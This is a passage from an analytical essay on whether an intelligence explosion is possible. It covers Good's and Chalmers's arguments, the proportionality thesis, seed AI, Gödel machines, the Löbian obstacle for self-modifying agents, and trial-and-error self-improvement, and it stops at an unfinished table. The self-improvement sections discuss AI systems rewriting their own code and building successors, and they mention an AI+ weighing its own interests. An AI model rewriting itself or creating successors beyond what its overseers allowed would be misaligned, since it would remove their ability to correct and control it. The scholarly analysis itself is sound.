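4. "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines gradually become a single global organism. He expected this takeoff to be very gentle.

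Uploading and biology are not on the list. The top two entries both depend on whether very large systems can work well without engineers planning every part, which is the question behind Murphy's Counterpoint. The two entries still seem to contradict each other.

Today's leading AI systems only partly fit his first scenario. They run on thousands of chips, but a company normally trains each one as a single system, whereas Vinge was thinking of shifting collections of processes. He wrote three days later that if some of those processes had at least human ability, even the idea of a persistent self would become strange.

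### Why "The Plan to Singularity" chose AI

Yudkowsky compared the routes to decide which one to work on. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he guessed when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He called these dates "best guesses" and didn't show how he had reached them.

| Route | How far it could go | Date guessed by Yudkowsky | What people must know first |
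|---|---|---|---|
| Mind design | Not limited by the human brain | 2020 | A method that produces general ability |
| Linking brains to computers | As far as the computer's share of the thinking | 2020 | How to exchange detailed information with neurons |
| Altering children's brains | Limited by trade-offs between abilities | 2030, when the children begin to contribute | Which changes help and what they cost |
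| Brain emulation | Faster and more numerous human minds, unless people alter them | 2040 | How every type of brain cell behaves, and how the cells connect |

He chose AI because he had a deadline. He expected advanced nanotechnology in about 2010 and thought it would probably lead to a war that could destroy humanity, so a superhuman mind had to come first. To meet the deadline, AI would have to arrive ten years earlier than he predicted, and uploading thirty years earlier. AI was also easier to speed up, which mattered because he expected the first adults with surgically improved rationality in 2015, only five years too late. He thought about $100,000 would be enough to start on AI, and volunteers around the world could contribute code. Research on brains couldn't be sped up this way, and children with altered brains would still have to grow up.

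Enhancement remained in the plan as an emergency measure. If nanotechnology came before AI, someone might attach tiny devices to a person's neurons to make them capable of writing the AI. But devices that worked safely inside a body would probably come later than nanotechnological weapons.

The deadline was wrong, since nanotechnology of that kind did not arrive in 2010, and without a deadline there is much less reason to prefer the fastest route. The point about investment has held up better, because programmers could improve AI with ordinary computers and see results within months. In 2000 Yudkowsky doubted that it mattered whether a superhuman mind had begun as a human baby or as an AI. He later favored enhancing people first, so that they could work out how to make AI safe.

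### The rival routes in 2025 and 2026

Moravec warned in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995) that imitating nervous systems directly would be very slow, partly because examining working brains is tedious. He allowed that new instruments might change this, and they have begun to. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome, or complete wiring diagram, of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A simple simulation based on it correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a fly feed when it tastes sugar. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, with recordings of activity from about 75,000 neurons. A human brain has more than a million times that volume. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation needs, such as how each connection changes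 as the brain learns.

In June 2025 the American company Nucleus Genomics began to offer parents undergoing fertility treatment predictions of their embryos' traits, including IQ. Selecting embryos this way partly avoids Algernon's Law, because it relies on thousands of small genetic differences that natural selection hasn't eliminated rather than on one simple change. But the gains are small. Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points even if the test captured all the relevant genetic differences, and real tests capture far less. Each round of selection also takes a human generation.

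Brain implants have advanced as medical devices. In August 2025, researchers at Stanford reported decoding sentences that people only imagined saying, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with up to 74 percent accuracy. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. These devices let paralyzed people do what others do with their hands and voices, but they don't yet make healthy people more intelligent. Language models do more for healthy people, without surgery, but they are a product of mind design.

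## Would a machine that surpasses its designers build still better ones?

Suppose that people do design a mind better than their own. The early argument then needs that mind to design a better one, and the next mind to do the same, for enough generations to leave people far behind. Good covered all of this with one inference in 1965. Written out step by step, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
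2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at designing machines.
4. So it could design machines better than itself.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but only because Good's definition of ultraintelligence includes skill at designing minds. A machine that was better than everyone at physics, medicine and law but mediocre at designing minds would not be ultraintelligent in his sense. We therefore can't infer from this argument whether the machines people actually build will have this skill.

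Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. A machine could be a far better designer than any person and still fail to improve on its own design, either because no better design exists or because the better ones are too hard for it to find. Good also compared the machine with individual people, but its designers would probably be a whole research field working for decades. Many copies of the machine might match that field, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

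Step 5 needs two further assumptions. The machine has to do what it could do, and the improvements must not shrink away to nothing.

Good (1959) had put the idea more simply six years earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that once a machine is "good enough", people can set it to work designing a better one, and an explosion will "clearly" occur. This version does not require the machine to excel at everything, a condition the inference never used. But it does not specify how good the machine must be. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This was a sensible admission, but it means he had no argument that such principles exist.

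Chalmers gets from step 3 to step 4 by considering who designed the machine. Let B be the best machine that people can design. A machine that surpasses people at design can design something better than B. If people designed that machine, it is no better than B, so it can design something better than itself. This conclusion follows if being a better designer means being able to reach better designs, but not if it only means reaching the same designs faster.

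### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers published his reconstruction in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. He wanted anyone who rejected the argument to have to say which premise was wrong. He distinguished three levels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average person.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

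His equivalence premise is that there will be AI before long. His extension premise is that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and his amplification premise is that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which he considered cautious. Each premise carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to try.

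Chalmers supported the equivalence premise with brain emulation and with evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected that intelligence might evolve on almost no planets, and only the inhabitants of those planets would be around to ask how hard it was. In that case, the fact that it evolved here is weak evidence that it is easy to produce. Chalmers agreed that the argument from evolution should have only a secondary role.

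The extension premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, because people can usually improve a program or run a learning process for longer. If the first AI came from a method that wasn't extendible, Chalmers thought it would help people find one that was.

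By Chalmers's definition, extending an extendible method produces a more intelligent system, so the question is whether the method that produces AI will be extendible. Training large networks has been extendible so far, since developers have repeatedly made more capable language models by using larger networks, more data and longer training. But a method can stop being extendible. Chalmers acknowledged that a critic could argue that this happens exactly at the human level, but he saw little reason to expect such a coincidence.

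### The step that has to repeat

Chalmers defended the amplification premise by mathematical induction, a form of proof that repeatedly applies a step shown to hold in general. He labeled the first AI+ as AI₁ and its creator as AI₀. He used δ for the difference in intelligence between them, and counted one system as significantly more intelligent than another only if it was ahead by at least δ.

The step relies on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a designer's intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. AI₁ is ahead of AI₀ by δ, so the best system AI₁ can design should be ahead of the best system AI₀ can design by at least δ. AI₀ designed AI₁, so the best system AI₀ can design is at least as good as AI₁. AI₁ can therefore design a system, AI₂, that is ahead of AI₁ by at least δ. The same reasoning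 applies to AI₂, and so on for as long as the thesis holds.

In a more formal version, Chalmers replaced the fixed difference with a ratio. Suppose people have a level of 100 and can design a machine with a level of 110. Their machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as they are, so its best design must be at least 1.1 times as good as theirs, with a level of at least 121. The next machine would then reach at least 133.1. After 49 generations the level has passed 10,000, a hundred times the human level. If each machine were only 1 percent better than its designer, reaching that level would take 463 generations.

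Chalmers noted that the thesis needs to hold for only one suitable type of system, and only over the required number of generations. His claim is therefore much more modest than one about unlimited intelligence, but it still needs dozens or hundreds of successful steps in a row.

### An endless chain that never passes 120

Chalmers described how the thesis might fail. A 10 percent increase in intelligence might lead to only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The calculation is simplest in points. Start from 100 and add 10, then 5, then 2.5, halving the gain each time. The levels are 110, 115, 117.5 and 118.75, and after n generations the level is

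120 − 20/2ⁿ

This is always below 120, however large n becomes. (If the gains are percentages of the previous level, the limit is about 121.)

| Generation | Gains of 10 percent each time | Gains of 10, 5, 2.5, … | Gains of 10, 10/2, 10/3, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115 | 115 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 117.5 | 118.3 |
| 10 | 259 | 119.98 | 129.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | just under 120 | 145.0 |

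In the chain with halving gains, every machine surpasses its designer and designs a better machine. Steps 1 to 4 of Good's inference could be true of every machine in it, but step 5 would still be false, because a level of 120 isn't far beyond 100. In the last column, the gains also shrink but the levels have no ceiling, though they take more than 12,000 generations to reach 200. We therefore need to know how quickly gains shrink as well as whether they do.

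Greater speed doesn't remove this limit. Chalmers combined Good's chain with Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, in which the machines' speed passes every finite bound within four years. If each machine is also 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence passes every finite level in the same four years. If the gain instead halves with each generation, there would still be infinitely many generations in that time, but intelligence would never exceed 120. Apart from their speed, the machines would not be much more intelligent than their designers.

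The AI researcher Drew McDermott made this objection in *Response to The Singularity by David Chalmers* (2012), calling the argument unsound because a series of increases that shrink exponentially reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that McDermott had overlooked a definition, which requires each machine in the series to be at least δ ahead of the one before. Chalmers was right about the logic, but excluding gains smaller than δ does not make larger ones more likely. The objection applies equally to the premise that each machine will be able to produce a gain of at least δ.

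McDermott (2012) also attacked extendible methods, claiming in *Theorem (informal statement)* that there are none in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P = NP is the conjecture that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. Most computer scientists think it is false, in which case some problems become hopelessly slow to solve exactly as they grow. But people became more intelligent than their ancestors without solving such problems exactly, and a designer can also make do with good approximations. Chalmers pointed out that he needed an extendible method only for the small step from AI to AI+, after which he expected more intelligent systems to find new methods.

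### The superteacher

At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience observed that Good's reasoning seems to work equally well for education. Chalmers turned this into a parody in which a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion.

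Hardly anyone would accept this argument, though it has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggested that it may fail because we may not be able to train a superteacher, or because a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching. The pupils' brains also set a limit that no teacher can remove.

A machine designer can change the mind it is working on as well as what that mind learns, so an early ceiling is less likely for machines than for teachers. But the parody shows that the form of Good's argument proves nothing by itself. Whether improvement would continue depends on facts about what is being improved, and for machines those facts were largely unknown.

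### Hutter on limits and scales

Chalmers counted 26 commentaries in the journal's symposium. About four wholeheartedly endorsed the singularity, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly skeptical and seven were thoroughly skeptical. Marcus Hutter's article was among the four, but it contains some of the best reasons for doubt.

The measure of intelligence that Hutter had developed with Shane Legg has a maximum, and in *Can Intelligence Explode?* Hutter (2012) asked whether this rules out an explosion. It would in a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, where perfect play is easy to learn. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no practical computer could work it out, so chess programs could keep getting closer to it without ever reaching it. Hutter thought the real world was vastly richer than chess. He saw no good argument that people are already nearly as good at achieving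 their goals as anything could be, though he couldn't rule it out.

His chess example also shows that the choice of scale can determine whether progress looks bounded. Suppose perfect play has the value 1, and a program's level I rises steadily towards it. If we measure the program by 1/(1 − I) instead, a level of 0.5 becomes 2, a level of 0.9 becomes 10 and a level of 0.99 becomes 100. This score goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect chess. Hutter considered the original scale more plausible.

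The same trick works on the chain that stops at 120. If we measure intelligence by 20/(120 − I), the levels 100, 110, 115 and 117.5 become 1, 2, 4 and 8. The machines are the same, but their measured intelligence now doubles with every generation, so the proportionality thesis appears to hold for them. Chalmers had conceded the opposite case, that rescaling can make a successful argument fail. The computer scientist Toby Walsh pressed the point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), noting that exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale.

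Chalmers's solution allowed only measures that match our intuitions about intelligence reasonably well. It would be safer to ask what each machine can do that its predecessor couldn't, since rescaling the measure doesn't change that. Hutter suggested that even a tiny lead might decide which of several very advanced competitors gains power, as a fraction of a second decides a race, although he admitted that the analogy was weak.

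Hutter also thought an intelligence explosion implausible if computing power stayed fixed, even if algorithms improved. Muehlhauser (2012) adopts a definition of intelligence as the power to achieve goals divided by the resources used. On that definition, a machine that achieves twice as much with twice the hardware is no more intelligent. If Hutter is right, intelligence in this sense seems unlikely to explode, although the machines' abilities still might. However, Hutter gave little argument for his view, and it conflicts with Good's idea that better design drives the process.

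He even doubted that anyone would notice an explosion. If a simulated society and its surroundings sped up together, its members would notice no change except that the outside world had slowed down, and people outside would soon be unable to follow events. Chalmers replied that some processes would probably not speed up, so the members could compare themselves with those, and that changes in how they thought, rather than how fast, would also be noticeable.

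Hutter assumed from the start a society of agents intelligent enough to build more intelligent successors, so he did not test this central step of the argument.

### Other objections from the symposium

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and logician, argued from the theory of computation that the chain could never reach AI++. He assumed that superintelligence requires a machine that can compute what no ordinary computer can, and an ordinary computer cannot create such a machine. Chalmers answered that if people are ordinary computers in this sense, then so are mice, so the same class includes minds as different as a mouse's and Einstein's. Bringsjord had given no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of that class. This reply seems decisive, since the definition of AI++ does not require a new kind of computation.

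Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, held that people would need to fully understand their own minds before they could design a better mind. Allen and Greaves had relied on a similar premise, and Chalmers rejected it because machine learning and artificial evolution may take a route quite different from the human one.

Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to matter. He argued that average IQ scores were rising by about three points a decade and culture was developing too, so intelligence would eventually reach any level without an explosion. He had made much the same complaint in 1998, when he remarked that almost anyone would accept a transformation over a billion years. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to only 90 points in 300 years, which might amount to AI+ but would fall far short of the gap between a person and a mouse.

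Prinz (2013) thought the most serious problem was that human life may end before any singularity. Chalmers could accept this without changing his argument, because it already allows for defeaters, and a catastrophe is one.

### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers grouped the ways in which an explosion might fail to happen according to what goes wrong:

- **Structural obstacles** mean that no ability amplifies itself in the way the argument requires. People may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they may be unable to design anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains may diminish.
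- **Correlation obstacles** mean that some ability does amplify itself, but the abilities we care about don't rise with it. Machines might become ever better at programming without improving at science or at making peace.
- **Situational defeaters** are unfavorable circumstances, such as disasters and shortages of energy or money.
- **Motivational defeaters** are decisions not to continue. People might ban the research, or an AI+ might conclude that creating a successor was against its interests.

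He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. A single AI+ that strongly wanted to create better successors might overcome them if it came first, but others might be able to stop one that came later. Hutter agreed that reluctance was the most likely cause of failure, though he didn't think it was very likely.

The correlation obstacles follow from an improvement Chalmers made to the argument. He showed that it needs only one ability that amplifies itself, perhaps programming, and other important abilities that rise with it, rather than a single quantity called intelligence. The other abilities may rise indirectly, since a machine that is good at designing minds need not be a good scientist if it can design a machine that is. This answers much of Kelly's objection that intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, because one of those abilities could drive the others.

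The condition "absent defeaters" excludes more cases than it seems to. Chalmers noted that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run short of some resource, and that one could count a shortage either as a defeater or as a sign that the ability was never there. If a machine knows how to find a better design but lacks the chips to test it, his conclusion can still be true even though no better machine appears. His argument is therefore about what a series of designers could achieve under reasonably favorable conditions, and it is a prediction only if those conditions hold.

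### The proportionality thesis bears the weight

The argument depends most on the proportionality thesis, which is also its least supported part. The repair of Good's fourth step makes one improvement plausible, provided that the machine can reach designs people can't. But a long series of improvements, each large enough to matter, requires the thesis to hold at every step. Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He thought the success of his argument might depend largely on the thesis, and he was a little disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on it.

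Chalmers defended this claim briefly, arguing that small differences in intelligence between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. In his example, Turing was not enormously more intelligent than an average person, yet he helped to design the computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. A 10 percent gain in intelligence might therefore lead to a further gain of more than 10 percent.

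The example shows that a small advantage in ability can have large effects. But the thesis is about how intelligent the designed mind is, and a computer of Turing's time was not a more intelligent mind than his. The example also covers only one step. Turing may have made a discovery that needed only a slightly better designer, while the next discovery of the same importance was much harder to make. A series of designed minds, each designing the next, would be much better evidence, but there was none in 2010.

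As a fallback, Chalmers suggested that even if gains in intelligence soon ran out, great speed might produce something close to AI++. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project, with hundreds of geniuses, achieved in five years, and compared the difference between it and us to the difference between a human and a dog. Such a being would transform the world. But Chalmers had stipulated at the start that speed alone doesn't count as intelligence, so this is a different conclusion from the one his argument was meant to establish, and it doesn't support the proportionality thesis.

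The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions still lack adequate support and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has overcome the case for skepticism. The hypothesis he rejects is stronger than the one in Chalmers's induction, because it requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate. A steady gain of δ per generation would take machines far beyond people, but growth would accelerate only if each generation also arrived sooner than the last.

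Thorstad's complaint about the thesis itself is justified, though. Whether the thesis holds depends on how quickly designers improve compared with how quickly better designs become harder to find. Yudkowsky later described Good's paragraph as being about "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment". On that reading, the question has to be settled by measurement, not by definition.

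## Can a mind redesign itself?

Max More based his 1998 objection on the human-level minds that already exist. Cognitive scientists study the mind for a living, yet they have not made themselves or anyone else more intelligent. He saw no reason why an AI of human ability should do better. It might think much faster than one person, but a community of researchers can make up for that by dividing the work. He thought the step to a greater mind was possible but might take years, decades or even centuries, because it would need fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

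Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. He replied that human scientists could not redesign their own minds. They did not wire their own brains, and nothing a brain discovers goes back into the process that wired it. Unlike a scientist with an idea for a better memory, a program that can edit its own code has a way to install the improvement.

In a post to Hanson on 8 September 1998, Yudkowsky used letters to distinguish three kinds of improvement. When evolution improves people, B improves A. If people took control of their own genes, A would improve B, which would improve A. C improves C only in a seed AI, his term for a program that starts out less able than a person but can understand and rewrite its own design.

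This explains why scientists can't install a better design in their own heads, but not why they haven't found one. An AI of human ability could open its own code on its first day, but it would know no more than its designers about why the code works, and they might know little if they had trained it rather than written it. More's point about better ideas still holds despite this reply, though a mind that can experiment on itself should find such ideas more easily than one that can't.

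Hanson asked where Yudkowsky got his conclusions, if not from other cases of growing intelligence. Human societies have long been improving their own abilities, and much of the gain has been in social organization. Yudkowsky answered that nature contains no self-enhancing intelligences, so analogies did not apply. He gave his own evidence as "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". *Coding a Transhuman AI* described the design, but it was only about half written when Yudkowsky announced it on 7 September, and nobody had built the program. Later in the same reply, he used an analogy himself, the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons. Hanson's comparison is also closer than Yudkowsky allowed, because a society that invents writing and schools is improving itself, and those inventions help it make more. But its members' brains stay much the same, whereas a seed AI could change every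 part of itself.

### Intelligence, efficiency and power

Yudkowsky used three quantities to describe how a seed AI develops. Power is the computing power available to the program. Efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets from a given amount of power. Intelligence depends on the other two and also affects efficiency, because a more intelligent program can do more to improve its own code. Better hardware takes months to arrive, so power stays roughly fixed in the short term, and at first the program can improve only through efficiency.

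He gave no numbers, but simple ones show how the model works. Suppose the program gains 10 points of intelligence, and the improvements it can then make to its code yield a further gain of *k* times 10 points, then *k* times that, and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the total gain is

10 × (1 + k + k² + …) = 10/(1 − k)

With *k* at 0.5, the gains halve each time, as in the chain that never passes 120. With *k* at 0.9, the program gains 100 points and stops. The program keeps gaining for as long as *k* stays at 1 or more. Yudkowsky called a program "bottlenecked" when added intelligence brought almost no added efficiency. His "Transcend Point" is the level at which each gain is enough to sustain the next.

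Since *k* can be different at every level of intelligence, a program might stall several times, and people would have to restart it by adding hardware or improving the code themselves. Yudkowsky reasoned that each gain either sustains the next or doesn't, so he expected a series of sudden rises and long halts rather than steady progress. This overlooks cases between a halt and a runaway, such as a program with *k* at 0.9, which goes well beyond its first push and then stops. The value of *k* also doesn't determine speed. If each round of improvement takes a year, even a process that never stops will look gradual. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he said that people might watch the rise in slow motion.

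The model does not determine the value of *k*, so Yudkowsky had to guess where a program would stall. He thought the most likely place was its architecture, the overall plan of its parts and how they work together. "An AI without architectural understanding can only optimize optimizers," he wrote. A compiler, which translates code written by people into machine instructions, illustrates this. Running an optimizing compiler on its own code produces a faster compiler. But the new compiler still translates programs in the same way, so running it on its own code again produces an identical copy. To do better, it would need a new method of optimizing, which it cannot invent. Lenat's program EURISKO had stalled in the same way, because it could improve its rules of thumb but could not program new fields for itself to work in.

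A program that understood its own architecture could give itself new abilities or design a different kind of mind. Yudkowsky therefore guessed that gaining this understanding would be the last great obstacle for a seed AI, and that the AI would face it while still below the human level. After overcoming it, the AI would pass the human level quickly, because it would combine human abilities with the advantages of a computer. He attached "no great force" to the claim that no later obstacle would follow.

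The amount of computing power matters too. In this model, a seed AI that starts out less efficient improves more steeply. Suppose the first one is so badly written that it needs a hundred times the power of a human brain. If it then becomes as efficient as the brain, it needs only 1 percent of its hardware to match its old level of intelligence, and it can use the other 99 percent to go further. But if human programmers use computing power more efficiently than nature does, a program might reach human ability on a tenth of a brain's power, with no spare hardware and no easy improvements left. He thought this program might stay at the human level for years.

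Yudkowsky twice wrote that More "could be right", because the similar intelligence of all people might reflect a universal barrier. He wrote that anyone guessing where AIs would stop "could do worse than to guess 'the same place as all the other sentients'". His own Algernon's Law also seemed to support More, since evolution would already have made any easy improvement to intelligence. He again answered by pointing to the process that wires the brain, where he thought any limit lay.

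The similarity between people is weaker evidence for a universal barrier than he feared. All people belong to one species with one basic brain design, so they give us only one observation of where a mind might stop. But his reasons for expecting a program to pass the human level were also weak, because they came from a design that no one had built.

Training has changed what it would mean to overcome the architectural bottleneck. A language model can learn about its architecture from its training data, but not about the mechanisms that have formed inside it, because even its engineers often can't identify them. It could therefore know its architecture as well as its engineers do and still lack the understanding that Yudkowsky thought decisive. But it might not need that understanding if it could design and train a successor with the same methods people used.

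### Can a machine make something more complex than itself?

Yudkowsky and More disagreed about what a self-improving machine was likely to do. Other writers asked whether mathematics rules out some kinds of self-improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed types of self-improving software and the computational limits on them. The oldest such worry is that a machine can make only things simpler than itself, because it has to contain a full plan of the product as well as the tools to build it. Each generation of machines would then be simpler than the last.

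John von Neumann showed in the late 1940s that a machine could be designed to build a complete copy of itself. His design has a constructor, which builds whatever a written description specifies, a copier, which duplicates descriptions, and a controller, which runs the other two. The controller has the constructor build a machine from the description, then has the copier duplicate the description, and puts the duplicate into the new machine. If the description is of the constructor, copier and controller, the new machine is the same as the original and can reproduce in turn. If somebody adds a part to the description, every later generation will have that part too.

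The machine avoids an endless regress because it uses the description both as instructions to follow and as text to copy without interpreting. Von Neumann concluded that there is a threshold of complexity. Machines below it produce only simpler machines, while those above it can produce machines as complex as themselves or more so. He had no exact measure of complexity and could not say precisely where the threshold lies.

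His result removes an objection to self-improvement but doesn't provide a method. Building a better machine still requires a better description, and copying the existing description doesn't produce one. Being above the threshold doesn't guarantee improvement either, since bacteria have been above it for billions of years and most of their descendants are still bacteria.

The programmer Matt Mahoney found a stricter limit on how much information a program can gain by rewriting itself. If the program gets no outside input and makes no random choices, anyone who has the first version can reproduce any later version by running the first and stopping it after the right number of rewrites. The shortest description of the program after *n* rewrites is therefore no longer than the description of the first version, plus the number *n*, plus a fixed overhead. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits,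 so a million rewrites can add only about 20 bits beyond that overhead.

But ability depends on speed as well as on information in this sense. A very short program can play perfect chess by trying every possible continuation to the end of the game, although no real computer could finish the calculation. A good chess program is useful because it finds strong moves in seconds. A sealed program could make enormous gains in speed without breaking Mahoney's limit. The limit does rule out learning facts about the world, such as the boiling point of an unknown liquid, by pure thought. A machine that reads, measures and experiments can take in new information, so the limit doesn't apply to it.

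### A machine that waits for proof

The Gödel machine is the clearest mathematical model of a mind that redesigns itself. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. *Gödel Machine*, a lecture text published by Serious Science, presents the idea as "in a certain sense" a formal version of Good's remarks on the intelligence explosion.

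The machine starts with three things:

- A problem solver, which deals with the world and may be quite poor at it.
- A set of axioms, which describe the machine's hardware, its own starting code, what counts as reward and whatever its designers know about its surroundings.
- A proof searcher, which runs alongside the problem solver. It looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now would bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone.

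When the searcher finds such a pair, the machine switches. The new program may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that any such switch is the best one available, given the axioms and the original search method. The alternative to switching is to keep the current code and continue the search, which includes any better rewrite the search would have found later. A proof that switching now is better must therefore account for those later rewrites, so the machine can't accept a small gain that blocks a larger one.

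This is a strong guarantee, but it doesn't limit how long the machine will take to find its first proof. The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of its time that shrinks as the program gets longer. If the programming language had only two instructions, a program 100 instructions long would get a share of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the search would take about 10³⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Computer scientists still call such a method optimal "up to a constant factor", because the factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. Schmidhuber stressed that the machine could reduce the factor by rewriting its searcher. However, it would have to find the proof for that rewrite with the slow searcher, and he left open which ready-made theorems its designers should supply to get it started.

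Two theorems limit the machine even if it has unlimited time. By Gödel's theorem, its axioms leave some truths unprovable, so it has to ignore some rewrites that would help. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, such as always being correct. Schmidhuber replied that a machine with a limited lifetime faces only a limited number of events, whereas Rice's theorem is about programs that must handle infinitely many inputs. The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. The machine might easily prove that doubling the speed of one of its subroutines is worth the time the change takes. It only has to work out which choice brings more reward, not how much each will bring.

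These theorems restrict which improvements a machine can *prove*. Schmidhuber went further and argued that if nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". This is hard to accept, since engineers constantly adopt improvements without proving that they are useful.

### Trusting a successor

A subtler difficulty arises when a machine that acts on proofs tries to build another that does the same. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied machines that approve building very similar machines with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

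Suppose a machine takes an action only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action achieves its goal. It considers building a successor with the same rule and the same system. It knows the successor will act only after proving in T that the action achieves the goal. To approve the plan, the machine has to infer "this action achieves the goal" from "T proves that this action achieves the goal". This inference seems to require only that the machine trust the system it already uses.

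Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, stands in the way. If T can prove "if T proves A, then A is true", then T can already prove A. The argument is short:

1. T can express a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then A".
2. Suppose T proves L. T can check that proof, so it also proves "T proves L". From these two results it proves A.
3. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves A".
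4. By assumption, T proves "if T proves A, then A". Combining this with step 3, it proves "if T proves L, then A".
5. But that is L. So T proves L, and by step 2 it proves A.

A system that endorsed all its own proofs would endorse any proof of a false statement, such as 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove that 0 = 1. A consistent machine therefore can't endorse all its own proofs, or all those of a successor that reasons as it does. Yudkowsky called this the Löbian obstacle.

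*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) gives an example of how odd this is. Suppose every possible proof in a system S is numbered, and consider the claim "proof number *g* does not prove 0 = 1". S can prove that, for every *g*, this claim is provable in S. If the proof doesn't end in 0 = 1, a simple check confirms it, and if it does, S is inconsistent and can prove anything, including the claim. Yet a machine that reasons in S can't conclude that the claim is true for every *g*, because that would prove S's consistency within S, which Gödel showed to be impossible for a consistent system of this kind.

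A mind designing its successor could avoid the obstacle by working out everything the successor will do and checking each action itself. But then it would have to do all the successor's thinking in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more intelligent one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term "Vingean reflection", after Vinge, for the general problem of reasoning about an agent whose choices you can't predict because it is better at choosing than you are. Standard decision theory is little help because it assumes that agents know every logical consequence of what they believe, and such agents could calculate what their successors would do.

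One way around this problem is to build a successor with a weaker proof system. A machine that uses T together with the assumption that T is reliable can approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can approve only a successor with an even weaker system, so a machine that started with a hundred such assumptions would run out after a hundred generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline but regarded them as only a partial solution.

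Later work has made partial progress on the problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* considers letting a machine act on a proof that it could prove a statement, as if it had proved the statement itself. This handles the numbered cases above, but similar gaps reappear when the machine reasons about truth in general. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle also affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief that underlie most models of agents in economics and philosophy. The proof carries over because an agent in these logics can combine its beliefs and recognize that it holds them. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the contradiction.

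The most promising route may be to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility, whereas *Embedded Agency* could report results only for more limited agents, such as those that accept any outcome above a fixed threshold.

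The obstacle does not stop a machine from building a more intelligent successor. It prevents a guarantee that every later machine will act only in ways that serve the original goal. People improve their own abilities through education without any such guarantee about their future decisions.

### Improvement without proof

The human brain evolved through random changes, and those that worked in practice tended to survive. No one had to prove beforehand that a change would help. A machine could improve itself in a similar way by trying a change, measuring the result and undoing the change if it didn't help.

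Schmidhuber had worked on a method of this kind, the success-story algorithm, before he designed the Gödel machine. In it, a program changes its own behavior, including how it makes those changes. From time to time, the algorithm checks whether the program has collected reward faster since each change than over a longer period that also includes time before the change, and it reverses the changes that fail this test.

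For example, suppose a program makes one change after 40 hours and another after 80. It collects 1 point an hour before the first change, 3 points an hour between the two, and 2 points an hour for the 20 hours after the second. The averages after 100 hours are:

| Period | Points | Hours | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
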